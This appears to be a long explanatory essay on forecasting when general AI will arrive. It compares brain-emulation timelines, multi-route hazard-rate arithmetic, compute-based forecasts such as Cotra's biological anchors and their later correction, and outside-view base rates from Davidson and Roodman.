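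In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, reported "91% behavior accuracy" from a brain model that used little more than the fly's wiring and a very simple type of neuron. The company had connected an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing virtual body. Virtual events, such as a leg touching sugar, activated sensory neurons in the brain model. The model then ran for 15 milliseconds, and the activity of a few hand-picked neurons made the body walk, turn, groom or feed.

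*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) points out that the brain model gave commands like "go forward", and controllers that other researchers had already trained moved the six legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control the legs, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

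Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* maps both the brain and the nerve cord of a male fly, so a missing map doesn't explain why Eon left out the nerve cord. The field lacks knowledge of how the mapped neurons behave and an agreed test of success. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, responded to the announcement by calling for standard definitions and tests. Until these exist, forecasters will find it hard to tell whether this route has reached even its first milestone.

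### When emulation could arrive

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated a date by simulating 100,000 possible futures. Each run had four steps:

1. Pick at random how much biological detail an emulation needs. This fixes the computing power required.
2. Pick a budget between a million and a billion dollars and a curve for the future price of computing. The hardware is ready when the budget buys enough power.
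3. Pick a year within the next thirty for serious research to begin, then add a delay for scanning (ten years on average) and a much more uncertain one for neuroscience.
4. Take the latest of the dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

In the runs that succeeded, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent came before 2040. In 20 percent of all runs, computers never became good enough. Including those failures moves the median to the early 2070s.

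These dates depend heavily on the data on the price of computing. With an older data set, the median date among successful runs was 2059, but 51 percent of runs failed, so there was no median date across all runs.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that Sandberg's curves made the price of computing level off by about 2040. Sandberg also tried curves that never level off, and the median date moved later, to 2115, because a steady exponential follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster improvement after 2000. Sandberg advised taking all the results "with a great deal of salt", since most of the inputs were his own guesses.

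Hardware arrived last in 56 percent of Sandberg's successful runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. In 2026 hardware no longer looks the most likely to arrive last, at least if fairly simple models of neurons are good enough. The memo estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, and AI companies already run bigger clusters. Sandberg warned that if neuroscience was the bottleneck, a breakthrough could come suddenly, after decades in which the field seemed stuck. There would probably still be some warning, because scanning a human brain in a year would, by the memo's estimate, take about 16,000 specialised microscopes and well over a thousand staff.

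The memo quotes an estimate from Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 survey, who suggests that the first human brain emulation could come in the late 2040s. His estimate assumes that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons and that somebody then spends tens of billions of dollars. He allows that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. AI could help, especially with tracing neurons, but it can't do much to speed up chemical preparation or growing neurons in a dish. Even if general AI already existed, the main steps would take a total of 7 to 20 months by the memo's estimates.

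The first emulations might not meet every definition of general AI either. The memo puts the running cost at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour for a mind that thinks at most about five times as fast as a person. An emulated accountant could do the accounts but would cost far too much to count as High-Level Machine Intelligence (HLMI).

Experts disagreed about whether whole brain emulation was a plausible route to general AI. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, 46 percent of the participants in conferences on general AI included emulation. None of the respondents from the hundred most cited AI authors did, and so far they look right.

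### Adding up the chances

Suppose that by some year machine learning has a 50 percent chance of producing general AI, and two other routes have chances of 20 and 10 percent. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent.

If the weaker routes succeed only when machine learning does too, they add nothing, and the chance stays at 50 percent. More routes raise the chance only if some of them can succeed when the best one fails, and a long list of routes doesn't guarantee that.

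Several of the routes on the 2014 list would probably fail together. Brain-inspired AI and simulated evolution both rely on training large neural networks, so an obstacle that stopped machine learning would probably stop them too. Emulation is more independent because, although it uses AI to trace neurons, the tracing software already works fairly well and doesn't need to be generally intelligent. Genetic enhancement hardly depends on AI, but it is so slow that it won't matter for decades.

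Hazard rates make the effect on dates easier to see. If three independent routes have constant hazard rates of 5, 2 and 1 percent a year, the combined rate is their sum, 8 percent a year. At a hazard rate of h, the chance of no success after t years is about e^(−ht).

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main route alone (5%) | 2.1 years | 14 years | 46 years |
| All three routes (8%) | 1.3 years | 9 years | 29 years |

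The extra routes bring the median forward by about five years, but the 90th percentile is still about 22 times as far away as the 10th in both rows. The probability of arrival reaches p after −ln(1 − p)/h years, so h cancels out when one percentile is divided by another. The gap between the two percentiles shrinks from 44 years to 27 only because everything happens sooner. The extra routes therefore do little to help a forecaster who doesn't know whether to expect general AI in two years or in forty.

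### Early dates and late dates

A constant hazard rate is a poor description of machine learning in 2026. Many people expect it either to produce general AI within a few years or to run into some basic limit. So give it a 60 percent chance of working at all, with a median of two years if it does. In the other 40 percent of cases, general AI has to come by a fallback route with a constant hazard rate h. The chance that it has arrived after t years is then

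0.6 × (1 − 2^(−t/2)) + 0.4 × (1 − e^(−ht)).

| Fallback hazard rate | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 6.3 months | 5.2 years | Never |
| 3% a year | 5.9 months | 4.1 years | 46 years |
| 6% a year | 5.6 months | 3.5 years | 23 years |

Doubling the fallback rate from 3 to 6 percent halves the 90th percentile but moves the median by only about half a year and the 10th percentile by eleven days. By the median date in the middle row, machine learning accounts for 45 of the 50 percentage points, so the fallback rate has little effect on the median. To reach 90 percent, the fallback has to succeed in three quarters of the cases where machine learning fails, and doubling its hazard rate halves the time this takes.

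More routes therefore give forecasters good reason to be confident that general AI will arrive by a late date, but help very little in predicting an early one. This fits Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments, which were mostly about whether general AI is possible. An argument that brains are machines should lower the probability a forecaster gives to "never", but it is almost no help in choosing between 2028 and 2031.

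Assuming a constant rate also overstates how much the fallback helps. If Schons is even roughly right, the hazard rate for emulation is close to zero for at least the next fifteen years. If the fallback can't succeed in its first fifteen years, the median is 5.2 years, the same as with no fallback. If its rate is then 6 percent a year, the 90th percentile is 38 years away.

Two of the August 2026 forecasts for an Automated Coder (AC) have much the same shape as the table. Brendan Halstead's percentiles were about 5 months, 2½ years and 23 years away, and Eli Lifland's were 10 months, 3½ years and 44 years. They may not have been thinking of brain emulation, since a forecaster can get the same long tail by supposing that machine learning works but takes much longer than expected. Either way, their late dates depend mainly on what would happen if the present approach stalled, and they can't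 learn much about that from news about the latest model.

### Shared obstacles

Chalmers's argument made an exception for what he called defeaters: disasters, a lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. For example, a war over the countries that make advanced chips would delay machine learning, simulated evolution and emulation together.

If the three routes' chances of 50, 20 and 10 percent already include a 40 percent chance of an obstacle that blocks every route, their chances in the remaining 60 percent of cases must be 83, 33 and 17 percent. If the routes are independent in those cases, at least one succeeds in 91 percent of them, or 54 percent of all cases. The shared obstacle removes most of the gain from having three routes, and no number of additional routes could raise the total above 60 percent.

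Real obstacles usually affect some routes more than others. A ban on large training runs would stop machine learning but might leave brain scanning and embryo selection legal. According to the memo, most of emulation's possible value lies in a world with a global moratorium on AI, which would give emulation time to mature. A collapse in AI investment would also affect the routes unequally, because private donors fund the Stanford project and philanthropy paid for the 2025 survey of brain emulation. Emulation's value as a fallback therefore depends on the obstacle.

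### Competition for people and money

Each route's chances depend on how much effort goes into it, although the calculations so far have held them fixed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and that the number is probably under 5,000 even with neighbouring fields included. According to the memo, spending on the scale of the AI industry would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but nobody is likely to spend that much before general AI arrives.

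Opening a second route can even delay general AI. Suppose machine learning has a hazard rate of 5 percent a year with all the money, and moving a fifth of its budget to another route lowers this to 4 percent. If the other route adds only half a percent, the total falls to 4.5 percent and the median wait rises from 14 years to 15. The result would be different if machine learning had more money than it could use well, because the transfer would barely lower its hazard rate.

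Competition can also make a fallback more likely to succeed than it seems. If machine learning stalled, some of its researchers and investors would turn to the weaker routes, which would get serious support for the first time. In the extreme case, where each route succeeds only when the others fail, the chances of 50, 20 and 10 percent add up to 80 percent. But investors who had just lost hundreds of billions of dollars on AI might not want to fund another approach to it.

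Work on one route can also help another. Bostrom expected emulation research to contribute to brain-inspired AI well before anyone had emulated a whole brain. If so, funding emulation would bring general AI closer even if no emulation ever ran.

### Routes nobody has listed

The 2014 list was fairly complete in its broad categories, since it included machine learning. But researchers didn't invent the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, until 2017. Anyone estimating in 2014 how soon machine learning would succeed therefore had to allow for an invention they couldn't describe.

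A forecaster can allow for unknown routes by adding a small hazard rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky later cited the possibility of such routes as an argument against forecasts based on computing power. In the example with the 3 percent fallback, adding one percentage point to the hazard rate brings the 90th percentile forward from 46 years to 35, but the median by less than three months. This addition therefore hardly matters for planning the next five years, but it matters a lot for estimating whether general AI will arrive this century.

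There is no obvious way to estimate that extra point, and unknown obstacles could cancel it. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, found that most forecasts of brain emulation had considered only a fraction of the technologies it requires. A route is complete only when its slowest part is, as in the last step of Sandberg's simulation, so a forecaster who forgets a part will usually predict too early a date. People tend to know less about parts that nobody has tried to build, and most of the parts needed for emulation are still in that position.

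## Measuring the distance in computing power

Machine learning, the route furthest ahead, improves as it gets more computing power. Some forecasters have therefore measured the distance to general AI in computation. They estimate how much general AI would need, project how much will be available, and read off the year in which the two meet. If the largest AI system today takes C operations to train, general AI would take R, and the amount available grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

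log(R/C) ÷ log(g).

R is the hardest of these to estimate, and forecasters have nearly always started from the brain, the only working example of general intelligence. The forecast depends on the logarithm of R, so even a large error in R moves the date by relatively little. If g is 3.6, an estimate of R that is a thousand times too high delays the date by a little over five years. An error in g matters more because it multiplies the whole wait.

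### Matching the brain's speed

The early forecasts were simpler and estimated only when a computer would be as fast as a brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec began making these estimates in the 1970s, when his adviser John McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec's computer did about a million operations per second and couldn't keep up with simple stereo vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls estimating the brain's speed at 10¹² operations per second and thinking that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could build a machine that fast in about ten years.

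Moravec's better-known estimate, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts from the retina. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching the whole brain takes 10¹⁴. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. He based his forecast on cheap machines because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person can do.

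Later writers often say that Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. That date comes from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which he estimated that human-level AI would need 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In 2004 Virginia Tech passed it by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, but the resulting supercomputer did not have human-level AI.

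In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) instead counted connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He called the hardware necessary but not sufficient, and thought people would get the software by scanning brains and copying their design. According to AI Impacts, he predicted in his 2005 book that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which it must pass for a person in conversation.

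Computing turned out to be much more expensive than Kurzweil had forecast. According to *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), a $10,000 chip could do up to 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2020. That is up to 10¹³ per $1,000, so Kurzweil's forecast required computing power per dollar to improve another 2,000-fold in three years. Reaching Moravec's figure required only a tenfold improvement by 2030.

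Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, spent the decade before that predicting that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) he worked out his probabilities more carefully. His most likely year was still 2025, his mean was 2028, and he was 90 percent confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. A reader asked how he could be so confident when other experts disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and trends in computing, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him.

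In 2009, 2028 was the mean of Legg's forecast, but later accounts describe it as a 50 percent date that he has held since 2001. The Decoder reports that he now gives a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning AI that can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. He expects full AGI three to six years after that.

The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasts by Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg have held up surprisingly well compared with those of their contemporaries. They also look better than those of the surveyed researchers who put machines as capable as people in the 2060s. But comparing speeds can't show whether anyone will find the right algorithms, which Legg already considered the main question in 2009, when he concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer.

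### From running a brain to training one

A machine learning system gets its abilities from training, which means running it a huge number of times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about 5 million games of Go. A forecast for this route therefore needs estimates of both the total computing for training and the speed of the finished system. Two researchers at the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, worked on these estimates. Joseph Carlsmith estimated the speed, and Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing for training.

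Carlsmith's main method is to estimate the number of signals passing between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. He assumed that a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, a computer would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating point operations per second (FLOP/s).

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ would be necessary. Scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain, but he gave this range little weight because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the retina's job requires. He cautioned that his estimates are of how much computing power would be enough, and that a better design than the brain's might need less.

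Cotra's forecast was for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The writer Scott Alexander explains her calculation in *Biological Anchors* (2022). She first raised the brain estimate tenfold, to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. At about ten operations per parameter, a network running at that speed would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had about 10¹¹.

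The cost of training such a network depends on what Cotra called the horizon, which is roughly how long the system has to act before it learns how well it did. A gambler at a slot machine finds out in a second, while the founder of a company may wait ten years. Cotra didn't know which horizon general AI would need, so she used three. She added three more anchors that don't depend on the size of a brain-like network:

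| Anchor | Basis | Operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over 10⁹ seconds of growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has, slow feedback | 10³³ | 10% |
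| Evolution | All computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor was far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* explains.

The evolution anchor is the product of 10¹⁶ seconds, 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal, which comes to 10⁴¹ operations, although some later accounts give 10⁴³ or 10⁴⁵. It treats every animal as a nematode worm, since the others barely affect the total. The lifetime anchor, at the low end, was slightly above the computing power used to train GPT-3. GPT-4 passed it in 2023 but was not general AI.

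### When somebody could pay for it

A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. A training run of 10³³ would therefore have cost $10¹⁶, more than a hundred times the annual output of the world economy. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- The price of computing would halve every two and a half years. It had recently been halving every three or four, but she expected new chips to bring back the older, faster trend.
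- Better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of GDP.

The result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, rounds the median to about 2050, and Alexander has also given it as 2053, but both dates refer to this same forecast. Cotra's personal median is separate, and had moved to 2040 by 2022, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It moved partly because she had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, and partly because she had become more confident that scaling up neural networks would reach it.

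In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, called the method the best available for making a best-guess estimate of the date. He later described it as a way to set bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's approach to the training requirement and added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Alexander gives its median as 2043, and the AI Futures Project gives 2040. The dates may differ because one is the median of many simulated runs and the other comes from a single run with Davidson's preferred settings. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, also estimates the requirement as Cotra did and gives 2034 when every input is set to its median.

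### How fast effective compute grew

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and AI companies' plans for later years. Most of his criticisms also applied to Cotra's forecast, and Alexander drew on them in a post-mortem of it, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Raw computing power contributed a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms contributed 3.0. Cotra and Davidson had allowed only 1.3 for algorithms, which leaves about 2.8 for raw computing power. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they did not account for companies training models for longer.

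GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, and Alexander puts the distance to general AI in Cotra's framework at twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The time needed to cross it depends on which of the two errors is corrected:

| | Raw computing, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
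| As forecast | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Raw computing corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 |

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude per year. Correcting that rate alone would have removed nine of the ten years.

Twenty-two years from 2020 is 2042, still a decade before Cotra's median. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 probably explain most of the gap. If spending doubles every two years, and the price of computing and the amount required each halve every two and a half, effective compute grows by a factor of only about 2.5 a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 31 years.

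The low figure for algorithms came mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computing six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed 1/44 as much as AlexNet, so efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered the rate further. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a simple test like image classification, but could not yet test improvements on a transformative AI, which might also need progress on several separate problems at once.

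The adjustment lowered a rate that was already too low. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and there was much more room for improvement at the frontier.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra with the report, described the same effect in chess during the debate over her forecast. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computing than the winner. With modern hardware, the saving would have been well over a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more for playing at the 1995 level. Algorithms mattered more for reaching the 2015 level, because a team could hardly have done that with 1995 algorithms on any amount of hardware. A rate of progress measured at an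 older level of performance can therefore be a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

Cotra was open about all of this. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), her announcement of the report, states that she had focused mostly on the report's high-level structure. In the report itself, she admits that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030. The AI Futures Project reports that the same kind of update gives dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound, because 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect, but this only shows that the model agrees with other forecasts. Forecasters can check the growth rates against data, but nobody will know whether 10³³ was a reasonable requirement until somebody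 builds general AI.

The corrected rate does make the anchors easier to test. Starting from GPT-3 in mid-2020 and growing 10.7 times a year, effective compute reaches the short-horizon anchor in 2027, the medium-horizon and genome anchors in 2030, the long-horizon anchor in 2033 and the evolution anchor around 2038. If general AI hasn't arrived by then, the brain was a poor basis for estimating how much compute it needs. These dates assume that growth continues at the same rate, but the AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that shortages of chips, investment or energy will slow it.

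### One number among many

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's detailed report mostly restated the assumption that if Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, continues for long enough, people will have enough computing power for anything, even rerunning evolution. He objected that she had spent her time on the wrong parts, and briefly mentioned that her forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers.

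Alexander never fully understood the complaint about Moore's law. He replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that a model that turns them into a date is still useful. Moore's law also didn't turn out to be the problem. But he conceded the more general point that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs that its author barely examined.

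Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the forecast was overconfident for a related reason. Cotra had used wide distributions for the training requirement but single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. In 2022 he also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected, though he had two more years of data than she did. By the table above, a range of 1.3 to 3.0 for the algorithm factor would have given waits ranging from 22 years down to 13. Cotra gave less than a 10 percent chance to a date as early as the median that many forecasters now give.

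Cotra let readers change the inputs, but changing several at once can easily mislead, as an experiment in Alexander's 2022 review shows. He changed the weights of the anchors, lowered the limit on spending and economic growth, slowed the fall in chip prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But faster algorithmic progress makes the date earlier, while lower spending and a slower fall in chip prices make it later. Because he changed them together, the effects partly cancelled, and he missed how much algorithmic progress mattered.

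The agreement between anchors was also less reassuring than it looked. Four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050, although the requirements ranged over seventeen orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year covers that range in only 31 years, so even very different requirements give dates in the same few decades.

### Whether the brain is any guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the anchors altogether. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive in the year when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in completely different ways, and he saw no reason to think they use computation in similar ways. He also expected researchers to find a different approach before the 2050s.

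Karnofsky replied that power consumption would be an interesting measure if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if AI had begun to handle vision and speech just as its consumption approached the brain's. Computation had both properties. This is a fair answer to the comparison with watts, but it supports computing power as a measure of progress much better than any particular anchor.

Yudkowsky also objected to the idea that algorithms improve by a simple factor. If they had become 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, the methods of 2006 should have matched the systems of 2021 when given 50 times as much computing power, which he thought plainly false. Mark Xu, a reader who defended Cotra, answered that any algorithm makes good use of extra computing power only up to a point, and that new algorithms mainly raise that point. Carl Shulman, another participant, added that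 researchers tend to find new algorithms once they have enough computing power to experiment with. If both are right, computing power can determine how fast AI improves even though old methods could never have reached today's results.

Critics also objected to how Cotra combined the anchors. David Roodman's main complaint in his 2020 review, quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was about her "ecumenical" approach. If the anchors are rival theories and at most one is right, a forecaster should average their probabilities, as Cotra did, which leaves a very wide range. If they are independent measurements of the same quantity, a forecaster should weight each by its precision, which gives a narrower range than any single anchor does. For example, two equally precise estimates of 10³⁰ and 10³⁶, each uncertain by three orders of magnitude, would combine to 10³³, uncertain by about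 two orders of magnitude. The anchors are more like rival theories, since evolution and a childhood are not really measurements of the same quantity.

In 2026 Alexander defended the average by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He said that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date. Some readers still thought that a method which gives real weight to the computations of nematodes was too far removed from the question it was meant to answer, and that its middle estimates were suspect too.

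Those critics also noted that independent errors in a rough estimate partly cancel, so a product of five guesses, each wrong by a factor of about two, is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But the cancellation doesn't help if one of the guesses has no connection with the truth. In Cotra's forecast, the smaller errors didn't cancel either, because they all happened to make the date later.

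The last dispute is about what has driven progress since 2024. Alexander thinks that no new paradigm has appeared and that Cotra's assumption of smooth, measurable progress has mostly held. He sees a break in the trend around 2024, when companies began letting models reason for longer before answering, but considers it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. His critics reply that this was just the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. GPT-5 probably used at most ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of GPT-5's improvement must therefore have come from computing done after training, which Cotra's model left out. Alexander's defenders answer that longer reasoning soon requires too much computing power, so it can add a couple of years' progress once but can't replace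 growth in training compute.

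## Base rates, and the dispute over multiplying conditions

The brain anchors give a useful date only if computing power is what limits AI progress. A forecaster who doubts this can ignore the technology and ask how often people have achieved goals of this kind. Forecasters call this an outside view, as opposed to an inside view like Cotra's, which reasons from how AI improves.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI research began. Each year this person hears how many researchers and how much computing power the field has used, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson calculates the probability this person should assign, in 2021, to AGI being built by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

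### A rule for repeated failure

Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 AI researchers had failed for 64 years, so the rule gives them a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021 and a 20 percent chance over the sixteen years to 2036.

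That is too high, because the same rule would have given them a 50 percent chance in their very first year and 91 percent within ten. Davidson therefore replaces the 2 with a number that reflects how hard the project looked beforehand. If f is the chance of success in the first year, the chance in the next year after n failures is

1/(1/f + n).

His central value for f is 1/300, so the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364. The chance of failing is 363/364 in 2021, 364/365 in 2022, and so on up to 378/379 in 2036. Multiplying these fractions cancels nearly everything and leaves 363/379, or 95.8 percent. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 4.2 percent.

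The 64 failures have little effect on this result, since they only lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone who expected the work to take centuries shouldn't be surprised that it wasn't finished in 64 years. The formula also gives a very long tail, and with these settings the median date for AGI is 2383.

The answer depends mostly on f. The year in which the count begins matters less, unless f is high:

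| First-year chance (f) | Count from 1650 | Count from 1956 | Count from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 3.7% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Davidson considered 2000 as a start date because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around then, and 1650 because philosophers were starting to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, which cuts the central answer to 0.2 percent. That figure counts all years equally, though a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technical progress than a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted the years by technological progress, the answer went back up to about 3 percent.

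Davidson also repeated the calculation with trials based on growth instead of years, counting either each 1 percent increase in the total AI research done so far or each fixed-percentage increase in the computing power behind the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so many more trials fit into the years before 2036. His central estimate rises to 8 percent when he counts research and 15 percent when he counts computing power.

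His overall estimate, which averages the three versions and puts some weight on AGI being impossible, is an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other settings he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

### Where the first number comes from

Davidson chose f using four comparisons, all of which he calls fairly weak. He gave most weight to ambitious goals that a serious scientific field had set itself, and lists eleven that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years. Because a list of successes makes such projects look easier than they are, he took 1/300 as a cautious estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that they suggest a value below 1/130. He also wanted f to be below 1/100, because otherwise the same method, applied to everything scientists were trying to build in 2020, would predict too many breakthroughs.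 Finally, he looked at notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to Davidson's report, called the method useless, arguing that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson defends the trials as only a convenient way to produce a spread of dates. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with the simple rule to within a factor of two. So the trials may not matter much, but readers who choose different comparisons will get different answers.

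### World output as a base rate

David Roodman, one of the reviewers of Cotra's report, looked at economic history instead. Over thousands of years, the world economy has tended to grow faster as it got bigger, perhaps because more people have more ideas. Roodman fitted a curve to this pattern and extended it into the future. According to Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky's blog, the curve implies explosive growth (more than 30 percent a year) by some date between 2043 and 2065.

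A simplified version shows why the date is so close. Suppose the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. An economy that starts out growing at a rate g would then reach infinite output in 1/g years. If growth starts at 3 percent a year in 2020, it would pass 30 percent after 30 years, in 2050, and output would become infinite after about 33 years.

Output can't become infinite, so the pattern has to break eventually. It may have broken already, because the world economy has grown more slowly since the 1970s than it did in the 1960s. The curve also contains nothing about AI. It is most useful as a reply to people who think growth on that scale is too strange to consider. It doesn't predict when cognitive work will be automated, which could happen well before or after such a boom.

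Economic history supports more than one base rate. Epoch AI reviewed another model, based on work by Robin Hanson, which counts how many times the economy doubled between one major change in its growth and the next. That model gives an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050. Two analysts can take an outside view of much the same history and still disagree by decades, because each has to decide what kind of event AGI is.

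### Weighing a base rate against detailed evidence

Davidson deliberately left out any evidence about how close AI is to the goal. His rule therefore counts the six years through the end of 2026, which brought ChatGPT and the first reasoning models, only as six more failures, for a total of 70. With f at 1/300 and trials counted in years, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 to 2.6 percent over those six years, because only ten of the original sixteen years remain.

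That makes a base rate a starting point, which other evidence should then move. The standard way to do this is to turn the base rate into odds and multiply by how much likelier the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. The table applies this to Davidson's low, central and high estimates:

| Base rate | Evidence 20 times likelier | Evidence 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
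| 8% | 63% | 99% |
| 18% | 81% | 99% |

The base rate still matters a great deal when the evidence is moderately strong, but hardly matters when the evidence is very strong. Nobody can measure the ratio, but a forecaster can still calculate how strong the evidence has to be. Anyone who accepts Davidson's 8 percent and thinks AGI by 2036 is more likely than not must believe that what has happened since is at least about twelve times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

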